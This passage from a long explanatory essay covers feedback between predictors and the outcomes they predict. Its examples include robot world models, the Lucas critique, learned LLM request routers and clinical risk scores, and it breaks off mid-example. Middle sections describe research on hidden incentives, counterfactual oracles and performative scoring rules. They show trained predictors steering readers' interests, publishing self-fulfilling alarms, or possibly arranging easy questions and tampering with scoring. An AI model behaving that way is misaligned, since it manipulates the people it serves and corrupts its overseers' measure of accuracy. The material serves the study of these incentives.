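Robot developers now use much larger *world models*, which predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given action. A policy can practise inside such a model without wearing out a real robot. The training data usually come from demonstrations by human operators, and most demonstrations succeed. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, identifies the field's bottleneck as extending a policy beyond what its original data cover without much risky practice in the real world.

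In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained six world models on expert demonstrations and tested them on 1,750 action sequences. They compared each prediction with what the same actions did in a physics simulator. On actions that the experts hadn't demonstrated, the average error in the robot's predicted movement rose by the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres, on a scale that also penalises visually broken predictions. Some predictions looked convincing but showed movements that the commands would not have produced. Training on a wider range of actions, including those of learned policies, reduced the errors and nearly halved them for one model. The wider training data covered the same categories of action as the test, so the improvement might be smaller for other categories.

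*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a loop much like Ross and Bagnell's to a real robot arm, with tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts into a bowl. World models trained on demonstrations tend to be over-optimistic because demonstrations contain few failures. Guo and colleagues therefore ran the current policy on the robot and trained the world model on the resulting successes and failures, along with the original demonstrations. They then trained the policy on attempts simulated by the improved world model. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and training on simulated attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points.

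Most developers freeze a world model after training, but an improving policy moves into the states that the model's training data covers least. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a real robot running the current policy while the policy trains in the model, and uses the robot's records to correct the model continuously. On three tasks, including tabletop curling, its success rate was 10.67 to 11.85 percentage points higher than the strongest rival method's. Part of that gain may come from another feature, which returns to important decisions in the model and tries alternatives.

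*WorldSample* (2026) stresses that real-world practice is expensive, because even methods that combine old data with live attempts need robot time and people to step in. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) can partly replace that practice by having people compare sequences generated by the model and choose the more realistic one, concentrating on cases where the model is uncertain. This reduced model exploitation in small simulated environments. The method relies on people being able to spot the model's errors, which is easier when a block passes through a table than when the model mispredicts a patient's response to a drug.

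### When people respond to the rule

Better coverage doesn't help if the same person in the same situation acts differently once the rule changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this undermines the use of models fitted under one economic policy to forecast the effects of another. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value a year, and the interest rate is 14%. Buying the machine and selling it a year later costs a firm $29. A permanent 10% credit reduces the price to $90, but it also reduces the resale value, because other buyers can get the credit. A year's ownership then costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

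Now suppose the credit lasts for one year at a time and then disappears for five years on average, and firms know this. A firm that buys while the credit is on pays $90 and can expect to resell the machine for the full $85, so a year's ownership costs only $17.60. While the credit is off, a year's ownership costs $30.70, rather than $29, because the credit may return and reduce the resale value. The credit therefore saves a firm $13.10 when it is on, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit does.

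In Lucas's model, extra investment is proportional to this saving. A forecaster who treats every tax change as permanent, as leading studies of the time did, would therefore predict less than a quarter of the real effect. If the credit came and went in alternate years, the forecast would be about a seventh of the real effect. These figures assume that firms adjust within a year, and Lucas expected the difference to be somewhat smaller if they adjusted more slowly.

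A pilot can mislead in the opposite direction. If a government tried the credit for one year, and firms expected it never to return, the saving would be $11.40. Anyone who used that result to predict the effect of a permanent credit would overestimate it almost fourfold, even if the government had chosen the participating firms at random.

Lucas accepted that the models of the time made good short-term forecasts. That success didn't show that they could be used to compare policies, just as accuracy on held-out records doesn't show how a predictor will perform once people act on its predictions. Lucas proposed modelling how behaviour depends on the policy rule. This is feasible only if the rule is stable and people understand it, because otherwise the forecaster can't tell what people expect.

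The Lucas critique doesn't establish how quickly or how far a particular relationship will shift when policy changes. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied the relationship between inflation and unemployment using British and American records going back to the nineteenth century. They found that wage behavior changed greatly when the gold standard ended in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. But Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little direct effect on the Phillips curve for at least two years after American monetary policy changed in October 1979, although the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates shifted substantially. One relationship fitted to old data may therefore hold for years under a new policy while another fails quickly.

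### A predictor that failed once it took over

A predictor trained on data collected under one rule can fail when it replaces that rule, even in a computer system, which has no expectations about tax policy. Companies that run large language models spread requests over many servers, and a *router* picks the server for each request. The best choice depends on how busy each server is and on its cache, which stores work on earlier prompts. If a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one, a server that still has the stored work can answer sooner.

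*Lodestar* (Lim, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict how long each server would take to produce the first piece of its answer. The training records came from two older routing rules. One sends each request to the server with the fewest requests, and the other weighs cached work against load. The predictions were fairly accurate on held-out records from these rules.

The researchers then used the network to route each request to the server with the shortest predicted time. Its predictions became systematically too short, and it could no longer rank the servers. The loss of ranking was the more harmful error, because underestimating every server's time by the same amount would not have changed any decision.

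Lim and colleagues attribute the failure to a *circular dependency*, their name for the feedback loop between the router and the servers. The new router created states that the old rules had not produced. Choosing the lowest prediction also tends to favor underestimates, as it did with the delivery routes. The experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

Their system, Lodestar, therefore keeps learning while it routes requests. It starts with a hand-written rule and retrains the predictor after every 1,000 new records. The training set combines the 5,000 most recent records with up to 5,000 older ones, chosen because they differ from one another and the model still predicts them badly. If a request or a server's state falls outside the range of the training records, Lodestar goes back to the hand-written rule. The predictor also isn't told which server is which. Otherwise it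 might learn that one server is fast, and Lodestar might overload that server, then swing away from it after the next retraining.

After about five minutes of learning, Lodestar reduced the average time to the first piece of an answer by a factor of 1.41 compared with the rule that weighs cached work against load. It reduced the 99th-percentile time by a factor of 1.47. A version trained only in advance performed worse, even though its training data came from the same stream of requests, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the difference.

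Some of these gains come from a hand-written restriction rather than the predictor. The predictor accounts for only the current request, so it may choose a server where the new work pushes out stored work that later requests need. To prevent this, the restriction limits each group of similar prompts to two servers when memory runs short. In one test, removing the restriction raised the average time from 1.9 to 3.2 seconds.

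Another experiment shows how the router reshapes the system. Halfway through 20,000 requests, the average share of a prompt that matched the beginning of others rose from 5% to 50%. One copy of Lodestar stopped learning just before the change. It had mainly learned to balance load, so it spread similar prompts over many servers, whose caches overfilled and lost useful work. The copy that kept learning began to send similar prompts to the same servers, because reusing stored work now saved a lot of time. Each cache became more specialised, response times fell, and learning from the new records led to still more specialisation.

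Both copies received the same requests, yet their records describe different systems. The feedback loop helped in this case, but the records from a specialised cluster can't show whether another arrangement would be faster, which is the weakness of any stable model.

The same kind of change also shows why old records are worth keeping. Average response time was 2.39 times as long with only recent records as with Lodestar's combination of old and recent ones. Using the full history reduced that ratio to 1.21, but training required more and more computation.

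### Keeping records of rare conditions

llm-d, an open-source system for running language models, uses a similar predictor. Mitra, Braun and colleagues, in *Predicted-Latency Based Scheduling for LLMs*, describe how it retrains continuously on recent traffic but sorts the records into groups, for example by how full a server's memory is. llm-d's *Latency Predictor*, the reference page, explains that each group has its own limit on the number of records. Without the groups, a long spell at 60% memory use would push out all the records from 30%, and the model would forget how servers behave at that level. Lodestar chooses old records by how much the model can still learn from them, whereas llm-d's designers decided in advance which conditions to preserve. Their method is simpler, but it protects only the conditions they thought of.

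llm-d normally prefers servers that already hold most of a prompt's stored work. For 1% of requests it ignores this preference and considers every server. The purpose is to spread stored work around the cluster so that a few servers don't end up with all the popular prompts. It may also make the training data more varied, but it is not a randomised experiment, because the predictor still influences which server gets the request.

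Two other features improve the data more. The router can choose servers by weighted random choice instead of always taking the best, which stops requests from piling onto one server. It also sends some requests to servers that it expects to miss a response-time target, so that a recovering server still gets traffic. Without those requests, a server predicted to be slow might never receive the traffic that could show the prediction was wrong.

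Mitra and colleagues report prediction errors of about 5% while the system was routing. In a benchmark based on a week of traffic at Google, the median time to complete a request was 9.06 seconds, about 32% lower than the 13.42 seconds with the best hand-tuned rule. In production, the time to the first piece of an answer fell by up to 40%. Sisodia (2026), in *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane*, accepts this as evidence that routing can become a learned control problem, but lists drift and the safety of exploration among the open questions. The results for both systems support continuous learning from live data, but they don't show how much deliberate exploration a router needs, because neither team measured how different amounts affect the predictor.

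### Records of what other people did next

Policy-free data can mislead even if they cover every state and nobody changes their behaviour. An action's value often depends on the actions that follow it, and a policy may choose different ones from the people in the records. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call this problem *predictor-policy incoherence* in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*.

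They illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart has a 50% chance of winning, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. If the model imitates the winners, it also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet it wins every time it starts with a diamond, because every winner who started that way played two more diamonds. The model favors hearts because random players are more likely to make a later mistake after starting with a diamond, even though the model itself would not make those mistakes.

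Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The chance that it starts with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two-thirds, four-fifths and eight-ninths. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges to a best strategy in any finite game of this type, provided the original players sometimes try every action in every situation.

They also study models that learn from experts who know more than the records contain. An expert trader buys before a price rises and sells before it falls, so the records show a profit after every trade. A model that imitates the trader without the inside knowledge guesses at random but still predicts a profit each time. They reproduced this *auto-suggestive delusion* with a 15-switch padlock. The expert players knew the whole code, but the model could not see part of it, which changed from game to game. Training on the model's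 own attempts cut the measured delusion to about an eighth. Accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the model mostly learned that its guesses might be wrong.

Two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 in noughts and crosses, where it moved first against a random opponent. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Noughts and crosses is a toy problem, but Guo and colleagues later used the same basic operation on their robot arm, retraining the policy only on its successful attempts, real and imagined. Their results don't show how much of the improvement came from removing incoherence.

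### Combining policy-free and on-policy data

Policy-free and on-policy records can each supply information the other lacks if they describe the same relationship. In the original hospital example, the policy-free records show a 50% risk without treatment but contain nothing about treated patients. Once the hospital treats half the group at random, the on-policy records show a 10% risk with treatment. A developer can pool the two sets of records and fit one model, as long as treatment is one of its inputs. Without that input, a model fitted to equal numbers of each kind of record would predict a 40% risk, which matches neither the untreated risk nor the 30% that the hospital now observes.

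Before pooling the records, the developer can fit a separate model to each kind and compare the models' predictions for situations that both kinds cover. If the predictions agree, the records differ mainly in which situations they cover, and pooling makes sense. If the predictions disagree, people may have changed their behaviour, or the policy may be reacting to something that wasn't recorded. Pooling would then average two different relationships, so the developer should instead use the records that suit the decision, as in the roadworks example.

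The proportions matter because the more numerous kind of record has more influence on the fitted model. If a developer starts with 1,000 policy-free records and adds 1,000 on-policy ones every round, only 10% of the data will be policy-free after nine rounds. Giving each policy-free record nine times the weight restores the balance, but it adds no information and the records still go out of date. Ross and Bagnell's loop collects fresh exploration data every round, which takes more work but keeps the data current as outside conditions change.

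An even split is a sensible default, but the reasoning behind Ross and Bagnell's bound works for any fixed share. For a given model error, the bound is lowest when exploration data make up *b*/(1 + *b*) of the total, where *b* measures how poorly those data cover the rival policy. If *b* is 3, that share is three-quarters. Developers rarely know *b*, but the formula gives a reason to explore more when the existing data are far from where a good policy would lead.

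Where mistakes would have serious consequences, the developer can introduce the policy in small steps and return control to the old rule in unfamiliar situations, as Lodestar does. Each record should also include the policy version, so that analysts can separate policy-free data from on-policy data. If people are likely to adapt, some of the on-policy data must come from a period when they expect the new rule to last.

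## Predictors rewarded for steering, and scoring only unread predictions

A predictor can lower its error by making the world easier to predict. The performatively optimal coin model, for example, did better than the stable one by making the coin less random. A model may steer this way even if its developer didn't intend it to, and the risk depends on how the developer trains and selects the model.

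Suppose a recommender predicts which articles readers will click on. *Gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its error on a batch of recorded clicks. Those clicks have already happened, so training doesn't reward the model for making future readers more predictable. But suppose the company runs 20 versions of the recommender for a month, each with its own readers, and keeps the most accurate. A version that drove away readers with unusual tastes could win because its remaining readers would be easier to predict.

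### Tests for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out which training methods lead to steering. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and *revealed* if training would teach the learner to exploit it.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers every round. Both average zero, so zero is the most accurate prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both has an average total squared error of 2 per round. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second has an average squared error of about 1.25 on the first and none on the second.

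Gradient descent passed the test, because predicting zero is better within any single round. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which developers normally use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets an easier task, so it scores well and is more likely to be copied. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often ended up steering.

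The other test is a game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a whole point off the next one. The learner's objective is to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. The test is meant to detect whether it cooperates instead, giving up reward now for a higher reward on the next move. Simple learners defected, but large populations of learners often cooperated.

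They did so even when replacement took place after every round. For example, in a population of five learners that all cooperate and earn nothing, one might switch to defecting, earn half a point and spread to a second place. But after its first round, each defector loses half a point every round because of its own earlier defection. The cooperators still earn zero, so they replace the defectors.

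*Q-learning*, which here keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action, sometimes failed even without a population, cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The learner had no access to its previous move but usually repeated it, so most of its records of cooperation came from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. This resembles the thermostat's bias, in which heating was correlated with unrecorded weather. The learner failed only with a particular starting point and otherwise always defected.

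Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its surroundings easier leaves the benefit to the next one. This cut steering nearly to the level of simple learners in both tests and prevented all the Q-learning failures. In one setting, with only 10 learners and replacement every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

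Swapping didn't noticeably reduce the effect of population-based training on readers' interests in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of reader increased that type's interest in the topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more, so every recommender changed its audience to some extent. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, it produced larger changes than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers suggest that swapping failed because the audiences had grown too different for one recommender to suit them all.

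These early experiments used small networks and made-up formulas for readers' behaviour. They show that changing the training method can bring out steering even when the measure of success stays the same, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Later work, such as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), studies related questions in language models.

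*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that choosing between saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment would also tend to favor versions that steer. Its proposed design doesn't use the consequences of deploying a model to train or select that model. A company with several recommenders could apply part of this idea by comparing them on the same records from readers whom none of them had influenced.

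### Why ordinary scoring rules fail

A forecaster who knows that people will react to a forecast may also have a reason to steer the outcome. A *scoring rule* sets the forecaster's reward once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Squared error, where lower is better, is proper as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

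Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the risk of a run is 20%. If it is 50% or higher, many panic and the risk is 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% are both self-consistent, because each matches the risk that follows its publication.

For a correct forecast, only the *p*(1 − *p*) term from the coin example remains, which is 0.16 at 20% and 0.0475 at 95%. A forecaster seeking the best score will therefore publish 95%, which makes a run almost five times as likely as publishing 20% would. An auditor comparing such forecasts with outcomes would find them perfectly accurate.

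When depositors react more gradually, the best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a forecast of *p* leads to a risk of

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

| Published forecast | Actual risk of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
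| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three forecasts are self-consistent, and two of them, 10% and 90%, score equally well. But the forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which is false and makes a run more likely than any other forecast would.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about how people respond, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the risk it leads to, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. With squared error and two possible outcomes, the mismatch is at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the coin example, the response strength was 0.1 and the optimal forecast was 75%, so the maximum possible mismatch was 2.5 percentage points, and the actual mismatch equaled it.

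When there are only two outcomes, other scoring rules can make the mismatch as small as the designer likes, but they are impractical. Suppose each point added to the forecast moves the risk by half a point, and the designer wants a mismatch of no more than one point. An exponential rule of the kind the researchers use would then have to reward accuracy about 4,000 times as much near 67% as near 50%. They proved that every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no rule can provide the guarantee for three or more outcomes. These rules still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast.

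Ordinary retraining avoids the incentive to steer because it treats each batch of outcomes as fixed. It moves the newspaper's forecast to 20% if the first forecast is below 50% and to 95% if it is above, regardless of which result is more predictable.

The essay *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a predictive model would steer towards whichever self-fulfilling outcome was easiest to predict, but its author later withdrew the argument as wrong. If a model gives one self-fulfilling outcome a 70% chance and another 30%, they will occur in those proportions, so retraining does not push the model towards the more predictable one. Ordinary retraining can still do harm, because a newspaper that begins with a false alarm will go on predicting bank runs and causing them.

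### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the reward for steering without knowing how people will respond. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions, and they call their design a *counterfactual oracle*. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random draw that the oracle can't foresee decides whether to hide the answer. It might do so 10% of the time.
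3. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise people read the answer and use it, but the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens.

Answers that people read can change the outcome, so the oracle is scored only on hidden answers, which can't change it. The scored outcomes therefore don't depend on the answers, as proper scoring rules require. The oracle has to answer before a draw decides whether its answer will be read or hidden, so it can't give one answer for scoring and another for readers.

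Suppose the newspaper uses this design, and the risk of a run is 20% when no forecast appears. Publishing a forecast of 95% would probably cause a run, but the predictor would gain nothing because published forecasts aren't scored. If the forecast stayed hidden, its expected squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.75², or about 0.72. A hidden forecast of 20% would have an expected squared error of 0.16, the lowest possible.

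The method applies policy-free data collection to the training signal. Each hidden answer works like a holdout set of one case, except that the developer computes the prediction and seals it. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the method as ordinary supervised learning that never stops and uses randomly chosen cases. These cases are picked at random after the model has answered, so they are as typical and recent as those in which people use the answers.

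Hidden cases can also correct a mistake that records from before the launch can't. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle could learn to predict either what will really happen or what would happen without its prediction. If no prediction influenced the training records, both approaches fit them equally well. Once people start responding to predictions, the two approaches give different answers, and an oracle that learned the wrong one scores badly on the hidden cases.

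### What an unread answer can't provide

The oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody reads them, so they can be wrong when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction was published, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

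As with other policy-free data, this is a fault only if the user wants to know what will actually happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future dangers want a warning that helps them prevent those dangers.

A prediction that comes true may also reveal very little about the world. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a cheque for £1 million but first asks the recipient to predict the gift. If the donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, the only correct prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more, up to a maximum of £2 million, the only correct prediction is £2 million. If the donor didn't read the prediction, the correct one would be £1 million in both cases, which at least reflects what the donor meant to give.

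Hiding answers forces people to manage without them and slows learning. If the system hides 1% of answers, only 100 of 10,000 questions are scored. A commenter in the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that the many zero rewards could mislead a learner, and another suggested not updating the model on those cases.

The design also restricts what people can ask and do. An oracle can learn whether a new treatment works only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden, because the second answer could influence the outcome. Rival companies with separate oracles could run into this problem without knowing it. If depositors are used to seeing a forecast every week, a missing one might alarm them.

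### Rewards that carry over to later questions

The design assumes that the oracle aims only for a good score on the current question. A published answer can't earn a score, but it can make later questions easier. If a published forecast causes a bank to fail, hidden forecasts about that bank will be easy for months. Gradient descent on one question at a time doesn't reward this effect. Selecting oracles by their average hidden score over a year does reward it, so random hiding doesn't protect against the kind of selection Krueger and colleagues studied. The same problem occurs in switchback experiments, where it is called carry-over.

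In the discussion of Dai's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that most commonly used algorithms roughly optimise each episode separately. Another commenter described an exception, an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. The model that lasts longest will be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps by arranging easy questions for itself. The commenter later agreed that this argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, but still thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms. The 2020 experiments support that distinction, since population-based training is partly evolutionary.

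Some commenters worried that a very capable model might come to pursue accuracy on future questions even though training never rewarded that. Such a model could behave perfectly on every scored question, so good scores can't rule this out. Others objected that the model might tamper with the scoring system. Dai answered that simply comparing a stored answer with an independently recorded outcome leaves much less room for tampering than a system that people operate after reading the answer. These objections matter for proposals to make powerful AI safe by limiting it to predictions, but they are only weak objections to using hidden cases to train a hospital's risk score.

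### Proposals that let people read every answer

Several proposals try to avoid steering without hiding real answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that uses its own world model to simulate the cases where its answer is hidden. People can read every real answer, but the world model has to predict accurately what would happen without an answer, and there may be no recent data to check this against.

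*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, neither gains by making the outcome easier for both to predict.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies another approach, which is to ask for forecasts that depend on a further condition. A forecaster could give one probability of a bank run if the government guarantees deposits and another if it doesn't. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through the government's choice, publishing them doesn't make either one wrong. But we can check only the forecast for the option the government chose. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a forecaster may then gain by misreporting, and a proposal to fix this by making the choice partly random. This randomness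 would serve the same purpose as the payment company's random releases.

When several forecasts would each come true, someone or something has to choose between them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without having goals, concedes that even a pure predictor would in effect make this choice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the choice to a separate part of the system, which follows explicit criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) instead has the oracle report a set of values. In the newspaper example, the oracle could report a range covering both 20% and 95%, which would show the editor that the risk depends on what the newspaper prints.

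## Checking a live predictor for feedback and reading its accuracy

A company may not know whether a predictor affects its own data. Large systems pass one model's output to several others, so an effect can return to the predictor by a route that nobody planned. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed a test that doesn't require the developer to know the route.

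One example is a search engine that predicts which pages are news. The model treats a high click rate as a sign of news, and the engine displays likely news pages more prominently. Those pages then get more clicks, which raises the model's next prediction for them. But a page's predictions on two successive days would be similar even without feedback, because it is the same page, so a correlation between them does not prove that there is feedback.

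### Adding noise to the predictions

Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between two predictions for the same case:

feedback = next prediction after publishing the current one − next prediction if the model had published nothing.

Nobody can observe both, and switching the model off may be impractical when other software depends on it. The test instead adds a small random number to each prediction before publication. This noise is unrelated to anything else about the page, so any effect it has on the next prediction must come through publication.

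Suppose that raising a published prediction by one unit raises the next prediction by *b* units. The estimate of *b* is the slope from regressing the next prediction on the noise:

*b* = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise).

The standard error of the slope is *s*/(*σ*√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the next predictions, *σ* is that of the noise, and *n* is the number of cases. If *s* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1, 10,000 cases give a standard error of 0.1 and a million give 0.01. A slope of 0.05 would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero with 10,000 cases but easy with a million. Doubling *σ* reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling *n*, but it also makes the published predictions less accurate.

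The developer can often reduce the standard error by using today's predictions. Most of the variation in tomorrow's predictions comes from lasting differences between pages, which today's predictions reflect. If today's prediction (before the noise) explains 96% of the variance in tomorrow's, subtracting the explained part reduces *s* from 1 to 0.2. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

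Wager and colleagues extended the method to curved responses and to jumps, such as a rule that promotes a page only if its prediction is above zero. They tried it in a simulation on a search-engine classifier that was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 records from log files, used half to fit the classifier, and added artificial feedback to the rest, using about six rules that raised certain features in the next period if the published prediction was positive. Over five simulated periods, with noise of 0.1 on the model's log-odds scale, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, although the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The researchers had specified where to expect a jump, which a developer looking for an unknown route might not be able to do.

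The test also can't measure feedback that is the same for every prediction. If publishing any prediction raised a page's next prediction by 0.3, the test would miss that effect. Measuring it requires some cases with no published prediction, as in a holdout set. The test also works only if each case responds only to its own prediction, which isn't true in shared systems. If a navigation app added separate noise to each driver's forecast, the effects on the road would largely cancel out. The app would have to choose a new noise value each day, add it to every driver's forecast, and treat each day as one case.

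A hospital patient may get only one score, so there is no later prediction to examine. The hospital can instead regress the outcome on the noise added to the score. In the original hospital example, each extra point on the score lowers the complication rate by 0.4 points. If the hospital added noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to 10,000 scores, it would estimate that slope with a standard error of about 0.09, small enough to detect the effect.

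### Assigning predictions by coin toss

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, go further and replace every prediction with a random 0 or 1, a form of *intervention testing*. Once the outcomes are known, a chi-squared test checks whether the two groups' outcome rates differ by more than chance would explain. The same comparison wouldn't work with a real model's predictions, because patients whom a good model labels "high risk" have more complications even if nobody reads the label.

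They also derived a formula for the number of cases required. If the outcome rates in the two groups are *p*₀ and *p*₁, with sum *S* and difference *D*, each group needs about

3.84 × (2*S* − *S*²)/(2*D*²)

cases for a test at the usual 5% level. Distinguishing 30% from 20% takes about 144 cases per group, but distinguishing 30% from 28% takes nearly 4,000. These figures are too low for planning. At this size, the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

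Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset collected to study whether predictions influence outcomes, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but the test found no effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny, and clicks were so rare that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records from the men's data. A position on a page isn't a prediction, so the study shows that the statistics work on real randomised records, but not that any predictor influenced its outcomes.

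Even in a large sample, a negative result is weak evidence that there is no feedback, because opposite effects can cancel out. If a "high risk" label led to treatment that helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally, the overall complication rate would not change. The researchers accept that their method can't rule out an effect in such cases.

They present it as a check that a developer can run before training any model. But people still have to act on the random predictions, and a random "low risk" label could be dangerous for a very sick patient. Adding a little noise to the predictions is safer where a wrong one could do serious harm, while fully random predictions suit low-stakes, reversible decisions such as the layout of a page.

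### Two kinds of accuracy

If a predictor affects outcomes, the usual measures of its accuracy are hard to interpret. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate people who will have the outcome from people who won't. The most common measure of it, the *AUC* (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome.

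A predictor's calibration can worsen while its discrimination, measured by AUC, remains good. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By 2011, deaths had fallen to 2.8% but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and did not steadily decline. Surgery and patients both changed during those years, so the figures are evidence of worsening calibration but not of feedback.

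Feedback can produce the same pattern. The example hospital's score of 50% was correct for patients left untreated, so its apparent overestimate of 20 percentage points equals the reduction in risk from acting on the score. The intensive-care model for patients with sepsis seems to raise false alarms for the same reason.

Balcarcel and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose trust in such a model and stop using it. They suggest recording how consistently clinicians follow its recommendations. If clinicians follow the recommendations closely and the model seems to overestimate risk, the treatment may be working. This is only a clue, because a model that really overestimates risk would produce similar records.

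Comparing an old model with its replacement can also mislead. Liley and colleagues give an example in which a better-fitting method looks worse in use. They simulated patients whose risk depends on two measurements. The first model was crude and gave only two scores, 73% if the sum of the measurements was positive and 20% otherwise. The second was a logistic regression, which matches the true form of the risk. When nobody acted on the scores, the average error was 12.4 percentage points for the crude model and 5.6 for the logistic regression.

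The researchers then let simulated doctors act on the crude scores before collecting the second model's training data. The better method's average error rose to 19.7 points, because care now changed abruptly where the crude score jumped from 20% to 73%, and a smooth curve can't follow that jump. Liley and colleagues recommend fitting both types of model to the same period's records before attributing the higher error to the new one.

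### Accurate models that harm patients

Accuracy can also stay high, or even improve, while a model harms patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that offers palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it helps them more.

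In this invented example, the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the first group, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the second, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The model was fitted when everyone got radiotherapy, so it correctly predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

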